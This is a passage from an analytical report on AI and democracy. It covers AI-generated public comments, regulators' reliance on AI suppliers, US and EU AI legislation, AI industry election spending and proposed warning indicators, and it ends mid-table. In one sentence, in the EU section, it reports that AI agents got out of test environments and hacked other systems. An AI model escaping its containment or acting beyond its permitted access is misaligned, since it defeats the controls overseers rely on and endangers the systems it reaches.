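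The duty was manageable because writing to an agency takes effort, so most people don't do it. Even without AI, determined groups could overload an office. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how activists sent so many records requests after the 2020 US election that officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections.

AI makes writing almost effortless and makes every message different. Bergstrom and West note in *Democracy*, a lesson in their online course on AI, that many of the fakes in 2017 used the same text thousands of times, which made them easy to spot. Staff can read an identical letter once and count the copies, but 20,000 different letters, at five minutes each, take about 1,670 hours to read, or most of a working year for one person. Honest senders can also overload an agency. In the UK, a service called Objector finds grounds for opposing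 a planning application and writes the objection. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours on a planning dispute of their own.

Once some groups send more letters, others have to do the same to be noticed, and the queue gets longer for everyone. The agency then has to filter. Suppose that 18,000 of 20,000 comments are fake, and the agency can choose how strict its filter is:

| Filter | Fake comments that get through | Real comments that get through | Real comments rejected |
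|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Moderate: stops 90% of fakes and 5% of real comments | 1,800 | 1,900 | 100 |
| Strict: stops 99% of fakes and 20% of real comments | 180 | 1,600 | 400 |

The moderate filter still lets through nearly as many fake comments as real ones. The strict filter removes most of those fakes but blocks four times as many citizens. A filter that looks for AI-written text would also reject comments from real people who used a chatbot to help write them. Agencies may instead introduce complicated forms or paid priority channels, which favour organisations with staff to deal with them.

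Federal agencies seem to be coping with public comments so far. Spangher and colleagues used AI models to compare comments with final rules, and found that about 30% of commenters had specialised knowledge. Agencies had adopted wording from about 11% of the comments on provisions they changed and 26% of the comments on provisions they added. Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, but it would be unlikely if agencies had stopped reading comments.

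Consultations on AI policy have also been fairly small. The 40 that Tran and colleagues studied drew 13,698 comments, an average of about 340. But the researchers included only consultations that led to a government response, so they would have missed any in which an agency gave up.

### Ways to protect consultations

Identity checks are the most direct remedy for impersonation. The South Coast agency is considering a secure portal and human verification for every comment. But checks can discourage people who worry about leaks of their personal data, and they rule out anonymous comments, which California's law on local public meetings allows. Light checks, such as asking for a postcode, deter fewer people but wouldn't stop a campaign that has a list of names and addresses. Asking senders to confirm their comments by email could remove most real comments along with the fakes if as few people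 replied as in the South Coast inquiry.

California has also passed a law, SB 1159, that bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a public agency. The version signed on 30 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), lets people use AI for their own comments if they send no more than a person ordinarily would. Opponents quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) feared that officials could dismiss a genuine request by declaring that it came from an AI. The ban may also miss its main target, because if CiviClick really didn't use AI, the ban would not have covered its emails, even if some were forged.

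The law is nevertheless evidence against a simple version of the loop. A campaign that may have weakened one agency's rule led legislators to restrict a use of AI, and the state Senate approved an earlier version of the law by 38 votes to none. Corrective responses like this make the loop gain negative. This one was probably easier to achieve because the campaign served the gas industry, so AI developers had little reason to defend it.

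ACUS recommends software that groups duplicate comments. This works well for form letters but less well when AI words each letter differently. Other remedies change how agencies ask for opinions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest panels of randomly selected citizens, because a campaign can't fill a panel with fake volunteers when the agency picks the members. They also suggest platforms that let people vote on short statements and use software to show where groups agree. Fake accounts could still vote unless the platform checks that each user is a real person.

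Neither method fully replaces written comments. A panel of ordinary citizens can judge whether a rule is fair, but it probably won't include the engineer who knows that a required safety test doesn't work. A vote on short statements gives that engineer no room to explain the problem. Agencies could use panels or platforms to learn what the public wants, and keep written comments for evidence.

### Expertise and dependence on suppliers

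An agency with time to read every comment still needs staff who can judge the contents. In a survey cited by Tran and colleagues, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. In AI policy, the regulated companies are often best placed to supply these. In Tran and colleagues' sample, a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work, although businesses did not dominate the evidence. A regulator without its own specialists may not notice if a commenter's own work leaves out unfavourable results.

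Agencies can also come to depend on AI companies for tools. Bergstrom and West estimate that a leading model cost around $100 million to train before 2025, which even large agencies could not afford. An AI regulator might therefore buy a model from a company it is supposed to inspect. The company could then change the model, raise its price or withdraw it during an investigation.

Downloadable models can make an agency less dependent on AI suppliers because it can run them on its own computers. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and reportedly trained for about $6 million. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a large customer can leave a supplier, though not quickly, since the department allowed 180 days for removing Claude. A small regulator would have less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

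Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers and keeping records of how AI contributed to decisions. Having several suppliers protects an agency if one withdraws its model, but not if all the models have the same bias. Spangher and colleagues asked a range of models how proposed rules should change, and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points people had made. For most models, the feedback overlapped most with comments from government, sharing up to 68% of their claims, and least with those from labour unions, sharing as little as 26%. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person didn't solve the problem.

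An agency that used such a model to predict public reaction would therefore tend to underestimate unions' objections. The test doesn't show that models misrepresent unions when summarising comments that unions have sent, which is an easier task. It also didn't measure whether a model favours its own developer, which would matter more to an AI regulator.

### AI as an aid to regulators

AI makes comments easier to write, but it can also help agencies read them. Spangher and colleagues write that at least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. Their own system extracted 13.6 million separate claims from the comments and linked many of them to the provisions they discussed. When people checked samples from 11 stages of the process, they found that 95% of the AI's labels were accurate.

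The researchers also tried the system on the net neutrality proceeding. The FCC had cited some comments individually, so an earlier study could match about 1,200 of them to the agency's responses. The system found 88% of those matches and also matched many comments that the FCC had not cited. So AI can find relevant arguments even in the largest set of public comments on record. It still misses some material, since the researchers could extract usable text from only about 71% of the comments. They didn't measure how much staff time an agency would save, or whether it would write better rules.

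### AI and ordinary politics

Much of what weakens agencies is unrelated to AI. In 2021 the Biden administration told federal agencies to base decisions on the best available science. Four years later the Trump administration withdrew the instruction and issued its own order on what counts as sound science (Tran et al.). An elected government can also cut an agency's budget because it wants less regulation, which is a normal use of its power whether or not the cut is wise.

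The effects of political and technological causes can be hard to separate because they multiply. Suppose an agency has ten reviewers who can each study 400 comments before a deadline, and it usually receives 4,000. If AI doubles the number of comments, the reviewers can study only half of them. If the government instead dismisses five reviewers, the rest can also study only half. If both happen, they can study only a quarter. Even without AI, the dismissals would have left half the comments unstudied, so it would be wrong to blame AI for the whole loss.

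AI tools could make up for either change by doubling the number of comments each reviewer can study. But a government might also treat the tools as a reason to dismiss half the staff. The remaining five reviewers could then study 4,000 comments, the same number as the original ten could without AI. If the supplier withdrew its tools, the five could study only 2,000.

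## Money, public opinion and AI law, 2025 to 2026

Legislators in the United States and the European Union have been fighting over AI rules since 2025, and US voters could vote some of them out in November 2026. These events are the most direct test of whether AI has left even a lasting majority unable to regulate it, or has at most slowed regulation down.

### Attempts to override state laws

States have written most US rules for AI developers, so the main fight in Washington has been over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it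 after a compromise collapsed.

Republicans in Congress tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the Commerce Department considered too burdensome. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needed courts to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

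The next attempt came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

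The 2025 ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them, while the 2026 draft would have replaced some of them with federal duties. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) quotes the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu on the "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, said that overriding state laws would be the foundation of any AI bill. A vote for preemption is therefore a vote for weaker regulation only if federal law would require less than the state laws it overrides.

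### Laws that states passed anyway

Three large states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe what the laws require.

| State law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
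| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's executive order, and seven months later Illinois passed the first state requirement for independent audits. Later laws were thus stricter than earlier ones in some respects, when they should have been weaker if AI were already undermining democracy enough to hold back regulation.

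Opponents did weaken both state laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and cut its penalties. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. CNBC reports that the changes brought the law closer to California's, which would be a reasonable aim even without industry pressure. A later legislature can raise the fines again, so the changes slowed regulation without removing the state's ability to regulate.

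Congress has passed no comparable law, though members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development, but thought they might not do so quickly.

### How much the AI industry spent

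Two networks of super PACs have supplied most of the AI money in federal elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one national framework in place of stronger state rules. Citation Needed's *Networks* describes Anthropic as the main funder of Public First, which started later to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports stricter rules, though critics suspect that Anthropic prefers rules that would help its own business.

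The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future supported the final version of the RAISE Act, and the head of Public First's parent organisation told CNBC he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law.

Published totals for the AI industry's political spending range from $79 million to several times as much. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives the lowest total, counting what AI super PACs spent for or against candidates in 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations, which a group may save or spend on something else. Citation Needed's *Money flow* also includes cryptocurrency companies and gifts to parties.

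| Total | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on federal candidates up to election day | White |
| $250 million | The same, plus $170.5 million from cryptocurrency super PACs | White |
| Over $180 million | Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $200 million | Money that the two AI networks said they had raised by July | CNBC |
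| $387.1 million | Political money of all kinds from AI and cryptocurrency sources, partway through the campaign | Citation Needed |

The networks' own announcements are the least reliable source for how much they have raised. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its filing for that year showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS. In April 2026 it announced more than $140 million, including affiliated groups (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million by July. The rest may be pledges, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

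Even the larger totals leave out much of the spending on state elections, which matters because state legislatures have passed most AI laws. Meta's super PAC planned to spend $65 million on state candidates, according to Futurism. That is nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the support at $19 million by including spending by other groups that favour AI safety rules.

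Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause on building data centres. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had spent heavily against Bores and may have helped to defeat him, but the seat still went to an advocate of AI regulation.

It's hard to tell what effect the money had. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him close to winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Calvin's group campaigns for AI safety rules, and the $15 million of advertising in support of Bores could also explain his rise.

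### Losses in the general election

Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, listed the results of the main races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money. The races below are those with AI money, though some of that money went to the candidates' primary campaigns.

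| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
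| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), and $612,000 against her from a group that wants stricter AI rules | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) and $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million, all from super PACs linked to Leading the Future. That was the most the AI industry spent on any competitive general election. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", won the race.

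AI companies lost much less than reports of a $250 million defeat for "crypto and AI" suggest. In the competitive races that White could call on 4 November, the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side, more than $64 million of it cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race. AI groups spent about $7 million on the first six candidates in the table, or 9% of their total.

The results are also weak evidence of whether voters want AI regulation. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, but the election went badly for Republicans generally. Marques in Alabama had money from Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, so he should have been less likely to lose if voters were punishing candidates for opposing AI regulation.

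The election showed that voters could remove the party that had led the attempts at preemption. But Trump remains president and can veto an AI law, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The new Congress may therefore have a majority for stricter rules and still be unable to pass them before 2029. That would be a long delay for a technology that changes this quickly, but voters will choose another president in 2028.

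### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can report a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, which claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races, a total of 84 out of 92, or 91%. If the money had made no difference, and its candidates had won the same 74 races and half of the competitive ones, they would have won 83, or 90%.

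Leading the Future had a similar record in the primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won, one had lost, and two were still waiting for their contests. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. (White's finding that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races includes cryptocurrency groups and primaries.) The general election was a weak test of whether AI money can win votes, because the AI groups mostly avoided the races where it could have changed the result.

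Donations to members of Congress in safe seats can still influence the law, because those members sit on committees and decide which bills reach a vote. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 in direct gifts from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Neither man needed help to keep his seat, so the donors probably wanted goodwill or access, which win rates don't measure.

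### Lost races and frightened legislators

A super PAC can lose elections and still get what it wants if legislators fear it. Suppose 20 legislators want to sponsor an inspection law for AI models. A super PAC threatens to spend millions against anyone who does, and 15 of them drop the idea. It then attacks one of the other five, who wins anyway. The super PAC has lost its only race, but the bill has five sponsors instead of 20.

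Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". The campaign against Bores could have sent that signal even if it did not change the result, because few politicians want to be the target of $8 million in advertising. Similarly, Clinton and Enamorado found that Fox News affected how members of Congress voted without affecting who won re-election.

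Some politicians were clearly not afraid to support AI regulation. In Utah, Doug Fiefia kept speaking about AI safety after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he won his race for the state Senate while criticising AI super PACs, Axios reports. In Illinois, La Shawn Ford, who had supported state laws on AI and cryptocurrency, won a congressional primary despite nearly $2.5 million in cryptocurrency spending against him (Fortune, 2026). But these examples include only politicians who went ahead, and a legislator frightened into dropping a bill would not appear in any list of results.

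Lawmakers' fear of these groups also depends on the groups' reputation for winning, which the 2026 results may have damaged. White argues that lawmakers have less reason to fear Fairshake now that Sherrod Brown has won in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry as a whole spent $64 million trying to defeat him. The argument is weaker for Leading the Future, because its most prominent target lost. Even so, Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

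### Public opinion and data centres

Surveys show broad unease about AI in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of adults hold this view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think development is too slow. A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in every one. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from how one survey worded its question.

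If AI companies were using their products to make the public friendlier to AI, they have not succeeded, though opinion might have been even more negative without that effort. Unease about AI also doesn't imply support for a particular law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may have no view on whether developers should report incidents within 72 hours or 15 days.

Most voters also cared more about other subjects. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

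On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures about data centres and voted against the data centres in 40, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Some of the seven votes in Illinois were only advisory.

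Data centres also became an issue for candidates. In Texas, the new Democratic senator, James Talarico, had promised to end a data centre tax exemption, which researchers expect to cost the state up to $3.3 billion. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a pause on data centre construction (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

The 40 wins are a selective record too, because measures reach the ballot mostly in places where opponents have already organised. Statewide polling suggests that opposition extends beyond those places, since 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban in October. The votes show that citizens could still turn a complaint into a binding local rule against the wishes of a rich industry. But voters objected mainly to noise, water use and electricity bills. A ban in Piqua does not restrict how a chatbot answers political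 questions, and the company can build its data centre somewhere else.

### Why business does better on quiet issues

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation for why AI companies lost on data centres but did better on the details of the RAISE Act. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as the issue attracted little public attention. Politicians relied on their expertise and had no reason to oppose them, since hardly any voters would notice. When an issue became prominent, politicians had more to gain from siding with voters, and business influence fell.

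Data centres are now a prominent issue because people can see and hear them, while the size of a fine or the definition of a "critical incident" gets little public attention. Culpepper's theory predicts that AI companies will lose public votes on construction and win private negotiations over reporting duties, and the events of 2025 and 2026 roughly fit that prediction. The theory also suggests that the companies' best opportunities come after a law passes, when an agency with few specialist staff writes the detailed rules.

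A company can try to keep public attention off an issue by campaigning on something else. Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that a branch of Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, ran for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. The advertisement praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, so voters could not learn from it why the super PAC wanted him in Congress.

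Spending on this scale can also draw public attention to an issue. Axios notes that the industry's fundraising made AI more visible to voters, and Leading the Future's attack turned Bores into a national figure. An industry that spends more to prevent regulation may therefore attract attention that weakens its influence, which would reduce the loop gain just when the companies are trying hardest. The effect will last only as long as the attention does, and voters may lose interest after a year without a scandal.

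### Whether policy usually follows majorities

The lack of a federal law despite public concern could mean that AI companies have prevented regulation, but it could also be normal in US politics. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, it found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect on what the government did. Even proposals with the support of 80% of the public became policy only about 43% of the time.

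Other researchers dispute the first result. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on about nine proposals in ten. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that when two groups have such similar views, the statistical method can miss average citizens' influence even when it is large. Gilens has replied that citizens who get what they want only because the rich want it too don't have much power.

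Both sides accept that popular proposals often fail, and this matters more for the question here. A minority can block a bill at many points in the US system, and could do so long before AI. If a policy with 80% support fails more often than not, two years without a federal AI law is weak evidence of anything unusual. A decade without one would be stronger evidence if voters kept electing people who promised to regulate AI.

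The dispute also affects how much influence citizens have for AI to weaken. If Gilens and Page are right, average citizens already had little influence over federal policy, and AI companies could escape regulation by the same methods as other industries. If their critics are right, a broad majority worried about AI should eventually get some of what it wants, provided many affluent people share the worry.

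### Delay and enforcement in the European Union

The EU has had a binding AI Act since 2024, but it has postponed some of the most demanding parts. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply in December 2027. For AI built into products such as toys and lifts, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission also had a practical reason to delay, because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

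The delay came without super PACs or an election over AI, so companies can slow a law down without American campaign finance rules. The EU also left the duties of the largest AI developers mostly intact. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

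The Commission's powers under the Act matter little unless it uses them, and the first test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the Commission lost that argument, the cause would be the law's wording rather than a loss of democratic capacity.

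### Ordinary lobbying and influence from AI

AI companies tried to influence these laws almost entirely by methods open to any rich industry. They hired lobbyists, gave money to candidates and paid for television advertisements. Campaign Legal Center compares this to the methods of the oil and drug industries. It is a real threat to AI regulation, but it fits step 1 of the loop only in the weak sense that AI helped to earn some of the money. Even that connection is weak for Leading the Future, since Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, were rich investors long before ChatGPT.

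The cryptocurrency industry is a useful comparison because it is also young, wealthy and worried about regulation, but doesn't sell technology that can persuade people. It spent $170.5 million on the 2026 elections, more than twice as much as the AI super PACs. After its spending in 2024, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. AI companies have so far won less from Congress with similar methods. If AI had given its developers an unusual political advantage, they should have done better than the cryptocurrency industry.

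AI could also make other kinds of influence possible. A developer might train its chatbot to play down the case for audits, or a platform's owner might use a language model to hide posts that criticise AI companies. Nobody appears to have documented either in the fights over preemption, the RAISE Act or the midterms, but few outsiders were checking for such changes during the campaign.

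## Signs that would show the loop forming

Regular measurements would make it easier to notice the loop starting. The best existing ones track the general health of democracy, so they provide evidence about step 2 but not about AI's contribution to it.

### Two ratings of American democracy

V-Dem, the research project behind the democracy scores for Hungary and Poland, asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts about specific features of countries they know, such as whether the legislature would investigate the executive for breaking the law. The combined score runs from 0 to 1. Part of it covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, such as free speech. The rest covers checks on the executive by courts and the legislature, and whether the law treats people equally.

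By this measure, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which Nord and colleagues call the largest one-year drop in US records going back to 1789. The score for the legislature's checks on the president fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61. Hungary took more than four years under Viktor Orbán to decline as much as the US has since 2023. V-Dem's experts rate most aspects of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 election. The next annual report will be the first to include the midterms.

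Several times a year, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks others in the field to rate American democracy from 0 to 100 and publishes the average. According to its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. The experts recently gave Mexico the same rating and the UK 83. Bright Line Watch (2026) surveyed 492 political scientists in October and again described a partial rebound.

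The two measures conflict less than they seem to, because V-Dem's latest score covers 2025 and Bright Line Watch's rating began to recover only at the end of that year.

Other assessments also suggest that US democracy is weakening. Wike's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026) found that several indices showed a decline in 2025. Schmitz's *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (2026) describes a 50-year low in the country's ratings from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rates one area of US democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as a serious concern. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors see the rule of law at its weakest in at least a decade.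 But these results are not independent of each other, because many depend on expert judgement and Bright Line Watch helped run the survey of legal experts.

### Whether experts exaggerate the decline

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for a global decline in democracy using facts that require less judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* describes the two explanations they considered for why expert ratings show more decline than these facts do. Leaders may have learned to weaken democracy in ways these facts don't capture, or alarming news coverage may have made experts more critical.

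*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three prominent democracy indices. It found a decline, but one that began later and was milder than some of the indices had shown.

Bright Line Watch has found that its experts overestimated how often harmful events would happen, so it now adjusts their forecasts based on their record. The experts may still describe the present accurately, but their pessimism about the future is a reason to be cautious about small changes in their ratings.

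The dispute is mostly about the world average. In a commentary printed with V-Dem's 2026 report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write that the report overstates the global decline. They point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their main score between 2024 and 2025. But they call the fall in the US score "the big story". Little and Meng (2024), in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, also accept that some countries are backsliding.

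Some facts about the US also fit the experts' view. In 2025 Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters, while President Trump signed 225 executive orders. These numbers support the experts' ratings but don't prove them, because gridlock could produce similar numbers.

### Signs for each step

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that tests of individual AI models miss damage to institutions, and call for evaluations of whole systems. The table lists nine proposed measurements. One is the share of US adults who use chatbots for election information, which Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026) puts at 8%.

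| Step | What to measure | Who publishes it | Worrying change | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New influence | Slant in chatbots' answers about AI rules | Nobody regularly | One developer's answers move towards its own interests | None |
| 1. New influence | Use of chatbots for election information | Pew Research Center | A large rise, mostly at one company | 8% of US adults, 2026 |
| 1. New influence | News channels and feeds owned by AI developers | Company filings, but no regular count | A developer buys a major news channel | X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube |
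| 2. Weaker institution | The legislature's checks on the executive | Nord and colleagues, yearly | A fall larger than the margin of error | US: 0.61 in 2025, down from 0.86 |
| 2. Weaker institution | Experts' overall rating of US democracy | Bright Line Watch, several times a year | A fall of five points that lasts for two surveys | 60 in July 2026, up from 53 in April 2025 |
| 3. Weaker rules | Enforcement actions per known violation by AI developers | Regulators, but no combined count | The rate falls, or only the government's critics face action | EU reportedly planning to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI |
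| 3. Weaker rules | Gap between public support for specific AI rules and rules passed | Pollsters and legislatures, separately | A wider gap than on other issues, even after supporters win elections | 64% of US adults say AI is developing too fast; no broad federal law |
| 4. More influence | Police purchases of AI surveillance after protests | Beraja and colleagues, for China | Purchases rise after a country loosens limits on surveillance | China, 2014–2020: up 0.20 SD for each SD of unrest |
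| 4. More influence | Political spending by companies that gained from a weakened rule | Election regulators | Spending rises faster than at companies that gained nothing | $79 million from AI super PACs in 2026, with no such comparison |

The thresholds are untested judgements. The bigger problem is that nobody regularly publishes the measurements most closely related to AI.

The easiest missing check to add would be a weekly audit that asks every major chatbot the same questions about AI bills. An audit that measured only whether answers lean left or right could miss a slant towards the developer, since both parties are divided over AI rules. To detect that slant, the audit should also ask about rules in which developers have no stake, such as food inspections. If one company's chatbot became more critical of AI inspections but not of food inspections, and rival chatbots did not change,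 the company's interest would be a plausible explanation.

Enforcement is harder to interpret, since a regulator may bring few cases simply because companies obey the law. Incident reports, which California has required since January 2026, could partly show how many potential cases there were. But companies write those reports themselves, so a fall in their number could mean either fewer incidents or less honest reporting.

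The gap between public opinion and law also needs a baseline, because popular proposals often failed in the US long before chatbots. The gap would be worrying if popular AI rules failed much more often than equally popular rules for other industries.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate warning system raises many false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose that a decline begins in 5% of country-years, where one country observed for one year counts as one country-year. This is a realistic rate, since Nord and colleagues identified ten new declines among 179 countries in the data for 2025. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of the declines and wrongly raises an alarm in 10% of the other cases. In 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

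| | Decline begins | No decline begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are right. The test is still useful because the chance of a decline is 5% before the test, 30% after an alarm, and about 1% if there is no alarm. A 30% chance is enough to justify an audit or a public hearing, but not a measure that would do serious harm if the alarm were false.

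The loop is probably rarer than ordinary democratic decline, since nobody has documented a complete case. If it began in only 1% of country-years, about 7% of the same test's warnings would be correct.

Waiting for two signs to agree would help if their errors were unrelated. With two such tests and a 5% base rate, 77% of joint alarms would be right, though the pair would catch 64% of declines instead of 80%. V-Dem and Bright Line Watch are a poor pair because the same mood among academics could affect both. An expert rating and a chatbot audit would be a better pair, since their errors would have different causes.

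A lower threshold catches declines earlier but raises more false alarms. V-Dem normally counts a decline once its index of electoral democracy has fallen by 0.1. Halving that threshold to 0.05 would add at least 24 countries to the 44 it already lists, and its researchers treat any smaller change as noise.

### Testing the signs on Hungary

Hungary had a long decline and then a sudden electoral reversal, so it tests whether a sign can detect both.

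| Sign | Warning of decline by 2014 | Warning of the 2026 reversal |
|---|---|---|
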